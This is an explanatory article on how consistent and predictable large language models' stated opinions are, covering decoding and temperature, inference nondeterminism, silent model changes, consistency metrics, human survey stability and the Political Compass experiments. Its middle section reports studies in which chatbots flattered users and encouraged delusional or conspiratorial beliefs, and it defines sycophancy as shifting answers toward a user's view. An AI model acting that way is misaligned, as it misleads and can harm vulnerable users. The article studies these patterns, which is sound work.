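# Consistency and predictability of stated views in large language models

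## How a language model comes to state a view

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and they form the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether the death penalty is ever just, or which of two policies does more good, a model can produce something that reads like an opinion. That opinion may be different if the question is reworded or asked again on another day. Researchers study the consistency of such answers, which is roughly whether they agree with one another, and their predictability, which is roughly how well someone could forecast an answer from other information. Both depend on how a model produces an answer, and the last steps of that process are simple enough to work through with a pocket calculator.

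### From text to a probability

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, along with any instructions a company has placed ahead of it, earlier turns of the conversation or documents that other software has fetched.

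From the prompt the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, work through the arithmetic with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with a learned list of numbers for each candidate token. The better the match, the higher the score, which the field calls a logit. In the toy case the scores come out as 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function called softmax then converts scores into probabilities that sum to one:

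p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

Here z(i) is the score of token i, K is the size of the vocabulary and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. When T is 1, the four probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

The decoding method determines how a token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the second most likely token in the toy case appears about one time in five. Temperature controls how random this draw is. With the same scores, the top token's share rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding for that setting.

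The model adds the chosen token to the text and scores the whole vocabulary again, and this loop repeats until the answer ends. If an answer opens with "Yes", the model generates the rest from a text that already contains "Yes", whether that word had a probability of 99% or 51%. The loop also explains why free-text answers seldom match word for word. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so two answers can take the same position in entirely different words.

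### Base models and post-training

The scores come from training, which has two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, from an enormous quantity of human writing that includes arguments for nearly every position. Given a question of opinion, a base model may answer it, but it may equally continue with more questions, as if the text were a questionnaire, or with a dispute between two strangers on a forum. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant with a characteristic way of answering, typically using example dialogues and feedback on which of several answers is better.

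Post-training also makes the output far less varied. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step (formally, the exponential of the average entropy per token). Post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five over a whole answer. At the start of the answer, where a bare "yes" or "no" usually appears, it fell by as much as from 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when the model was given a short opening in the style of an assistant. This suggests that the base model could already produce such low-variety text and that post-training mostly makes it do so by default. It is less clear how much each stage of post-training contributes, which *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports varies with the training recipe and the size of the model.

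Post-training can narrow a model's outputs even on tasks that call for variety. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments by West and Potts in which base models did better than their post-trained versions at generating random numbers and at games that reward unpredictability. The post-trained versions kept producing particular outputs.

Post-training doesn't necessarily make a model's views consistent. A model can put 99% on "yes" under one wording of a question and 99% on "no" under another. Post-training may change which answer is most likely, as well as sharpen the distribution. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every direct comparison. The paper considers whether more deterministic output could explain the gap,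 and notes that sharpening alone would not change the most likely answer.

### What counts as a stated view

A stated view is an answer in which a model takes, or declines to take, a position on a question of opinion, value or preference. "The voting age should be sixteen" is a stated view. So is "there are good arguments both ways and I would not choose between them". The definition covers only the text and leaves open whether the model holds anything like a belief.

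A factual answer differs from a stated view because it can be checked against something outside it, such as a map or a measurement. The distinction is not always clear. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had chatbots score 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their effect on the American population over fifty years. His prompt tied the scores to lives, national income and the health of institutions, and asked for evidence rather than political judgement. The scores are still stated views, because nobody has an answer key to check them against and scoring requires weighing lives against damage to institutions.

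A refusal can be hard to distinguish from a neutral view, because an answer that weighs both sides without choosing one can look much like one that declines to discuss the matter. Only the balanced answer expresses a position, and treating refusals as neutral views can hide differences between models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in conversations about abortion. The releases differed in which users got an answer and in what those answers said. When the analysis scored each refusal as a neutral 5, the average no longer showed the change.

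Finally, an action has an effect outside the conversation. Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent, a model whose output other software carries out as commands to look up an order, issue a refund or pass a case to a human. The model generates these commands token by token, just as it generates an opinion about refunds, but only the command causes a refund to be issued.

### A small lean and a large one

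Suppose a model must answer a question with "yes" or "no", and ignore every other token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, note that with two tokens the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, in which only the difference between the two scores matters. At temperature 1 this difference equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

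p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = z(yes) − z(no)

Suppose d is 0.2, which gives "yes" a probability of 55%. If rewording the question subtracts 0.6 from d, the log-odds become −0.4, the probability of "yes" drops to 40%, and "no" becomes the more likely answer. If d is instead 4.0, the same 0.6 reduction lowers the log-odds to 3.4, and the probability of "yes" falls only from 98.2% to 96.8%.

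Temperature changes what an observer would see of this. The table gives the probability of "yes" before and after the rewording.

| Temperature | Small lean (0.2, then −0.4) | Large lean (4.0, then 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% → 40.1% | 98.2% → 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% → 31.0% | 99.97% → 99.89% |
| 0 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

People often set the temperature to zero to get stable answers, and this mostly works for repeats of one prompt. But it can make answers less stable across wordings, because it can turn a shift of fifteen percentage points into a complete reversal. A researcher who records one greedy answer per wording cannot see that both answers had probabilities near 50%. Enough repeats at temperature 1 would reveal this, since two runs of the original wording would disagree about half the time for the small lean and about one time in thirty for the large one.

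The example leaves out the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. With that reasoning, the final "yes" depends on hundreds of earlier tokens, each with its own scores, so a single pair of scores no longer gives the probability of "yes" over many runs.

### Chance and rounding

Sampling is the most familiar reason a repeated question gets different answers, and in principle the easiest to remove. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value called the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed will therefore produce the same answer, provided the arithmetic is also identical.

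Even at temperature zero, when no token is drawn at random, commercial services return different text for the same prompt, because rounding makes it difficult to repeat the arithmetic exactly. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing a token's score involves many such sums.

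*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the order of additions can differ between two runs of one prompt because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so another user's request can change the last digits of a score without any information passing between the two requests. A more common explanation is that the many processors inside a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gives results that are identical to the last bit.

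To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

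Such differences seldom matter for a one-word answer. Fu and colleagues ran prompts 50 times each on four models and tracked the token probabilities instead of the finished text. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% by as much as 5%. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the probabilities moved noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9, because the softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. At temperature zero, a rounding error therefore changes the answer only when the top two scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains. A long answer is more likely to change than a short one because generating it involves more near-ties.

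Consistent routines fix the problem but run more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with them and 26 without, though the lab had made little effort to optimise them. Software for running models has begun to offer these routines as an option. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes their addition to SGLang, which is widely used. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes another remedy, storing the model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. People who use a chatbot through its website cannot choose either remedy.

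### A changed prompt

A model can answer two different prompts differently without any randomness, because its input has changed. The visible question is only part of that input. In Vasilyev's study, each chatbot scored the same list of presidential actions twice in a row, each time in a fresh chat, and the two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. The average difference between consecutive days was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. The list contained the same items on both days but in a different order. Vasilyev thinks the order is the likely cause, although his design cannot fully separate its effect from that of a day passing.

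Users cannot see some of the prompt. Researchers usually query models through an API, a channel for other programs, while the public uses a website that may add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of conversation through both channels, with a second model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of the delusion, through the API as on the website. The results cannot show which hidden part of the system caused the difference, but the difference is a reason for caution about any claim that "ChatGPT thinks X" when the evidence came through the API.

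### A changed model behind the same name

A company can also replace or reconfigure the model and keep the name. Vasilyev's study documents a recent case. He put his questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through the ordinary consumer interface. On 27 September the interface of the French company Mistral changed, most visibly in a new label on its private mode. From that day the chatbot's average confidence in its scores of presidential actions was 2.92 out of 5, down from 4.05, and the average size of those scores, ignoring plus and minus, was 2.50, down from 3.20. Confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. A user asking the same question after the switch would have received a milder and more hesitant judgement, with little on the screen to explain why.

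A change in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came with even less warning. At its two effort settings, the model scored 8% and 14% of actions as having no effect on five days in the week before its successor came out, compared with 0.2% to 2.5% at other times. The length of its comments, its reported knowledge cutoff and Anthropic's published instructions for it did not change. Vasilyev picked out those five days after looking at the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but a cruder comparison of all days before the successor's release with all days after it still found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures. He does not know the cause. It could be a different model, a different configuration or a change in routing, which are hard to tell apart from outside.

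Kirgis and colleagues found a larger swing when they compared their API results from October 2025 with August runs of the same test, both through the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest". Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a difference in the testing procedure is less likely to explain the reversal. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and it concerns conduct in conversation more than stated views.

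To tell whether a new version changed a model's answers, researchers need to know how often the old version gives contradictory answers to the same question. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they found that the same version gave contradictory answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. News can also change a model's answers, particularly if the chatbot can search the web. To account for this, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, sorted their questions in advance into those whose answers should follow the campaign and those whose answers should stay the same. A change in the second group points to a change in the system. They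 queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and found both slow drift and sudden jumps across the dataset, only some of which they could match to updates that companies had announced.

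## What consistency and predictability mean and how they are measured

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured one kind of consistency by asking one version of GPT-4 the same questions twice. Consistency is a relation between two or more answers, so a single answer, however firm, cannot establish it. A claim that a model is consistent should therefore specify which answers the researchers compared and how similar they had to be. Predictability is a relation between an answer and what a forecaster knows before seeing it.

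### Kinds of consistency

| Kind | What changes | Two answers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing in the prompt | One question about the voting age, asked in two fresh chats |
| Paraphrase | The wording | "Do you think abortion should be legally allowed?" and "Do you support the legality of abortion?" |
| Format | The order or labels of the options, or the type of answer requested | A multiple-choice answer and a free-text answer on nuclear energy |
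| Related questions | The question itself | Whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal |
| Language | The language | One question in English and in Japanese |
| Conversation | The user, or the earlier turns | One question from a supporter of gun control and from an opponent |
| Word and deed | Whether the model answers or acts | A stated preference for honest reviews and the reviews the model then writes |

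In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) built a set of more than 8,000 questions to measure consistency across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, across translations, and between multiple-choice and free-text answers. They expected answers to related questions to agree less than answers to paraphrases, because someone may object to euthanasia on moral grounds without wanting the law to forbid it. Researchers also need to code answers to related questions as support or opposition before comparing them. For example, a "yes" to factory farming counts as opposition to animal rights, while a "yes" to giving animals the same rights as humans counts as support.

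Deciding whether a paraphrase keeps a question's meaning takes judgement. Moore and colleagues read 657 English paraphrases of questions on controversial topics and removed three that subtly changed the question. One of them asked whether offering undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship is the government's responsibility, while the original asked whether the government should provide one. For the German, Chinese and Japanese questions, they recruited annotators, who judged that all the paraphrases asked the same thing in 69% of the sets. That is well above chance, but in many of the other sets a model could change its answer because some readers would see the paraphrase as a different question.

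Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, divide prompt changes into finer categories. Some keep the meaning but change the wording, through paraphrases, near-synonyms, spelling mistakes or logically equivalent instructions. Others change the layout, such as spacing and separators, or relabel or reorder the answer options. Before comparing answers, they convert substituted labels back to the originals. Otherwise, a model that answered "A" in one version and "1" in another would seem to have changed its answer even when both labels stood for "agree".

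Questions of opinion have no answer key, so a model's answers can only be judged against its other answers. A change between answers isn't always a fault. Moore and colleagues point out that someone using a model to simulate the members of a social network may want its answers to vary as a real population's would.

### Predictable to whom?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators" of AI systems, meaning measures of whether a system does what it should. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of the same set of trips. A simple function of how winding the road is forecasts one system's success well, while others fail in patterns that are harder to foresee. A passenger who can check the map before setting off would be better served by the more predictable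 system, because they could tell when it was likely to fail.

A model's stated views are predictable to the extent that someone can forecast its answers. The forecaster might know the question, the order of the options, the user's politics or the model's earlier answers, and each of these can make different answers predictable. If a model is highly consistent across paraphrases, for example, its answer to one wording predicts its answer to the next. But someone who has never seen that model answer anything may have no idea which side it will take. A predictability score therefore means little without a list of what the forecaster was allowed to know.

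A forecast can be uncertain because the forecaster lacks relevant information (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome depends on chance (aleatory uncertainty). More observation reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which studies how predictable AI systems seem to their users, includes both among the facets of perceived predictability. One crowdworker it surveyed expected a system to become "more and more predictable" with experience. That expectation is reasonable for a model that answers consistently, but not for one whose answers depend on a random draw.

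### Four imagined models

Consider four hypothetical models that answer yes-or-no questions of opinion. The first-option model always picks whichever answer comes first. The no-opinion model always answers that it has no opinion. The 60% model answers "yes" with 60% probability and "no" otherwise, regardless of wording, format or language. The agreeable model always gives the answer its user favours. This is an extreme case of sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards the user's apparent view without a good reason.

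| Model | Same prompt, asked twice | Question reworded | Options reversed | User with the opposite view | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-option | Same answer | Same answer | Opposite answer | Same answer | The order of the options |
| No-opinion | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Nothing more |
| 60% | Agrees 52% of the time | Agrees 52% of the time | Agrees 52% of the time | Agrees 52% of the time | Nothing helps beyond the 60% |
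| Agreeable | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Opposite answer | The user's view |

The 52% is the probability that both runs say "yes" (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) plus the probability that both say "no" (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The model is therefore only slightly more likely than a fair coin to repeat itself, although its probabilities are identical under every wording. Whether it counts as consistent depends on whether one compares distributions or individual answers. Even a forecaster who knows everything about the model can be right only 60% of the time, by always guessing "yes". At temperature zero, however, the same model would always say "yes", so its runs would always match and the forecaster would always be right.

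The no-opinion model passes every test in the table, so a high score may reveal little about a model's views. Researchers could rule out its usual answer with a forced choice, where the model must pick one of the listed options and none is neutral, but they would then be measuring its behaviour in a situation it normally avoids.

A model can also pass a single type of test and still be inconsistent. One that tends to agree with the user would look stable across a hundred paraphrases of a question if none of them revealed the user's opinion. Pairs of prompts that invite opposite stances on the same issue would be more likely to expose the inconsistency. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 such pairs, based on controversies taken from Wikipedia. A second language model, checked against human annotators, judges whether the two responses to each pair are consistent.

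### Counting matching answers

The consistency ratio is the share of prompt variants that receive the most frequent answer to a question. Kamal and colleagues compute it for each question i as

C(i) = [largest number of variants with the same answer] / [number of valid variants]

If a model answers "yes" to seven of ten wordings of a question and "no" to three, the ratio is 0.7, the share of answers that match the most frequent one. The minimum is 0.5 with two options and about 1/K with K options.

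Random answers usually score above that minimum, because whichever answer comes up more often by chance counts as the majority. A fair coin averages 0.75 over two variants, 0.62 over ten and 0.54 over a hundred. The 60% model, sampled once for each of ten variants, averages 0.65, which is hard to distinguish from the coin's 0.62. A ratio of 0.65 therefore means something different in a study with three variants than in one with fifty, and readers also need to know the number of answer options to interpret it.

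Scores below the random average are also informative. Suppose a question has four options, and each of four prompt variants lists a different option first. A model that picks at random scores 0.53 on average. A model that always picks the first option gives a different answer each time and scores 0.25, because it follows its rule perfectly.

Another approach counts pairs. If the ten answers are seven "yes" and three "no", they form 45 pairs, of which 24 match, or 53%. Unlike the consistency ratio, the expected share of matching pairs doesn't change with the number of variants. It does depend on how lopsided the answers are. A model that says "yes" to 90% of questions under each of two wordings would agree with itself on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of them even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

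kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If this model's answers agree on 90% of the questions, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means full agreement.

Significance tests need to account for the fact that ten variants of one question carry less information than ten separate questions. Kamal and colleagues therefore use a generalised estimating equation, a kind of regression that allows answers to variants of the same question to be correlated.

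### Comparing probabilities

A count of final answers treats a near-tie and a certainty alike. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is, can work on probabilities instead:

H = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + … + p(K) log p(K)]

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The 60% model's entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the coin's. Moore and colleagues observe that entropy computed only from the top answer under each wording cannot distinguish a model that narrowly favors opposite answers under two wordings from one that gives each of those answers all the probability. They also found that entropy falls slowly as agreement rises. It is still about half a bit when eight of nine answers agree.

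They preferred the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which takes the logarithm of p/q for each answer and averages it using the probabilities in P. That quantity changes if P and Q swap places, and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to an answer that P allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M:

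JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 when one distribution gives "yes" a probability of 100% and the other gives "no" 100%. In the earlier example of a small lean, rewording moved the probability of "yes" from 55% to 40%. The divergence is 0.016 bits, under 2% of the maximum, even though the most likely answer changed from "yes" to "no".

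Divergence can also separate random variation from a reaction to wording. A split model might always answer "yes" under six of ten wordings and always answer "no" under the other four. Pooled over the ten wordings, both this model and the 60% model give 60% "yes", with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The pooled entropy equals the average entropy within each wording plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the wordings, generalized to more than two distributions. All of the 60% model's entropy is within the wordings, while all of the split model's comes from divergence between them, so someone who knew how the split model reacts to each wording could predict its every answer.

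To compare many wordings at once, Moore and colleagues use a slightly different extension. They find the centroid, the single distribution with the smallest total Jensen-Shannon divergence from all the others, and then average the divergences from it:

D(P(1), …, P(n)) = average over i of JS(centroid, P(i))

Nielsen (2019) gives an algorithm for finding this centroid. The paper calls the result the D-D divergence and says that a complete flip between two answers scores about 0.46. The formula as printed gives a different figure. When one wording yields a certain "yes" and another a certain "no", the centroid is an even split, and its divergence from either answer is 0.216 in natural logarithms. The paper's figure matches the square root of this value, 0.4645.

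The reported maximum for three labels also matches the square root of the printed formula. When three distributions are each certain of a different label, the formula gives 0.318, its square root is 0.564, and the paper reports about 0.56. The appendix doesn't mention a square root. It states that the measure is exactly half the usual Jensen-Shannon divergence for two distributions, but a full flip contradicts this with or without the root. Software may explain why the reported values differ from the formula. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a function that returns the square root of the divergence by default, and an example in its documentation compares a certainty with an even split and gives 0.4645.

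Taking the square root matters when scores are read as a share of the maximum. The shift from 55% to 40% is about 1% of the maximum under the printed formula and about 11% after taking the root. This does not undermine comparisons between models scored with the same calculation, including the paper's finding that large models were about as consistent as its human participants. But a score of 0.2 in this paper is not comparable with a 0.2 in a study that reports plain divergence in bits.

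### Order and patterns across questions

When a model rates or ranks things, rank correlation shows whether it keeps them in the same order. Kendall's tau considers every pair of items and, when there are no ties, equals

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

If a model ranks four policies 1, 2, 3, 4 under one wording and 1, 3, 2, 4 under another, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau does not depend on the size of the ratings. If an update halved every score that a chatbot gave to presidential actions, tau would still be 1, even though the ratings would be much milder. Tau is undefined for the no-opinion model because there is no order to compare.

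A stricter test uses a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Researchers check these choices for cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) or fit a Thurstonian utility model, in which each outcome has a numerical value plus random error.

Correlation between answers can also show whether a model's views are consistent with each other. A model might say "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and 60% of the time when asked whether it should be legal. The two answers would match in 52% of conversations if they were independent, and in all of them if the first determined the second. Measuring each question separately can't distinguish these cases, because the share of "yes" answers to each question is the same in both.

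Libovický (2026) developed a measure for this purpose in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. He asked four small open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of values and beliefs, and treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions and compared the resulting table with the same table for real respondents. He calls the difference between the tables the self-correlation distance. One version of Mistral came closest to the average American answers when it reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, its mean squared difference from those averages was 0.022, about the gap between two Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, compared with at most 0.95 between any two of the human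 populations he studied. The correlations between its answers were too strong, as if each simulated respondent followed a simple ideology more strictly than people do.

The decoding method changed the result even more. Switching to greedy decoding with the same prompts raised Mistral's mean squared difference from 0.022 to 0.188, well beyond the largest gap between countries. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* also examines correlations between different values within a single session, and reports that standard prompts fail to reproduce the human pattern.

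### Forecasts and base rates

Researchers measure predictability by building a forecasting rule from some of a model's answers and testing it on others, which are held out. The rule's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If a model answers "yes" to 80 of 100 held-out questions, always guessing "yes" is right 80% of the time, and a rule that is right 85% of the time makes only a quarter fewer errors. The score also depends on which answers are held out. If one paraphrase of a question is used to build the rule and another to test it, the rule may only have to repeat an answer from the first set, and the score then reflects paraphrase consistency.

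Forecasts can also be probabilities. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower scores are better. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.40. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

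*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can affect how good forecasts look, although it studied language models' forecasts of people's answers rather than chatbots'. The study gave fourteen models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and position, and asked for the probability of each possible answer to 68 survey questions. Averaged over all the employees, these probabilities matched the human totals much better than rounded answers did. But all fourteen models did worse at forecasting individual answers than a table of how often other respondents had chosen each answer. A regression fitted to real people's profiles beat that table by only 1.0%, so the profiles contained little information useful for forecasting the answers. Claims to predict a chatbot's opinions need a similar baseline, such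 as the answers other chatbots give to the same questions.

### How consistent are people?

It would be strange to require a perfect consistency score from a model if people do not come close to one. Political scientists have long studied how stable people's answers are. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, compared with the ten expected by chance. He estimated from voting records, not repeated interviews, that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side twice.

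Converse found that people's answers in the first of three interviews predicted their answers in the third about as well as their answers in the second did. This is evidence against the explanation that people had changed their minds, because gradual change should make a recent answer a better predictor than an old one. He proposed a "black and white" model in which some respondents have a perfectly stable opinion and the rest answer at random. The model fitted almost exactly on the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. It fitted the other questions less well, and he thought a small group of people whose opinions had really changed might account for the difference.

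Under this model, a test with few repetitions will count some people who answer at random as stable. If a share s of respondents is stable and everyone else flips a coin, agreement between two interviews is s + (1 − s)/2, so agreement of thirteen in twenty implies that 30% are stable. But a quarter of the coin-flippers will give the same answer three times in a row, and they would make up 37% of the respondents who never changed their answer. The language model that gives one answer 60% of the time will give three matching answers in a row 28% of the time.

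Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, examined questions that Americans answered twice in 1980, six months apart. Between 45% and 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Converse's figure of thirteen in twenty is higher, but his questions had fewer possible answers, which makes chance agreement more likely. Corrected for chance, the two results are nearly equal, with a kappa of about 0.29 at the middle of Zaller and Feldman's range and 0.30 for Converse's figure.

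They explained the instability differently, arguing that most people have no ready-made opinion on the exact question in a survey. Instead, people have considerations, or reasons for favouring one side, which often conflict, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. One man in an earlier interview study could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought most rich people undeserving but was also angry at "welfare cheats". His answers could change from one occasion to the next even though he had thought about the matter and cared about it.

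This account also explains why the questionnaire itself can change the results. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Presumably the earlier question made people think about fairness. Respondents who answered at random would not react so systematically. A third group of researchers holds that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman object that this "measurement error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody has said what it consists of. Zaller later conceded that his own work had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people who care strongly about a particular issue. Converse had similarly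 found that respondents who raised an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to questions about it.

These human figures are only roughly comparable with those for models, because the test conditions differ. Months or years passed between the interviews, while researchers usually test a model's paraphrases within a short period and in separate chats. Moore and colleagues asked people the same questions they gave the models, but each participant saw all the paraphrases of a question in one sitting and could remember an earlier answer, which could have made people look more consistent. However, participants could answer only "yes" or "no", while the models' scores used probabilities, so a person who wavered slightly around an even split would count as having reversed completely. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate human inconsistency for this reason. The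 difference between people and models shrank when they measured both by the entropy of their final answers.

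## Rewording the question and changing the answer format

In January 2024, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave ten language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In their paper, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), the researchers counted twelve earlier papers that had used this test on language models. Ten of these had pressed the models to pick an option, and none had shown that its results would hold if the prompt changed. The models tested in 2024 are now long out of date, but later studies still build on the experiments' design, which changed one feature of the prompt at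 a time.

### Getting a model to choose

The team first asked each model for its opinion of a proposition and listed the four options, without telling it to choose one. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr, a small open model, never chose an option. The fourth GPT model chose one once in 62 attempts. Two versions of Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, to 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions, while Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to 6.5%.

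The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. It refused to answer in only 6. Most of the answers the test could not score were therefore stated views of a kind, because the model discussed the proposition and declined to take a side.

Four increasingly forceful instructions affected models very differently. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions under all four. GPT-4 gave almost none under any of them. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned a lost job. Röttger and colleagues argue that the side a model picks when forced is poor evidence about the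 model. That seems right as a default. A forced answer could still be informative if it predicted something else, such as which side's arguments the model puts first in a summary, but a researcher would have to show that it does.

### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

For the paraphrase test, the team used GPT-3.5 and the first version of Mistral 7B, which had given the most valid answers, and kept the instruction about the lost job. They reworded only the request in front of each proposition, for example from "What is your opinion on" to "What is your view on".

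When the prompt asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions, the test placed it at (−1.5, −1.9), slightly left on the economic axis and slightly libertarian on the social one. When the prompt told the model to state its opinion, the test placed it at (−3.2, −4.4). Mistral's position changed by about as much, from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but each moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

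Rewording also reversed individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Because the temperature was zero, the experiment cannot distinguish near-ties, which a tiny change in the scores can reverse, from confident answers that changed with the wording.

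### From listed options to free text

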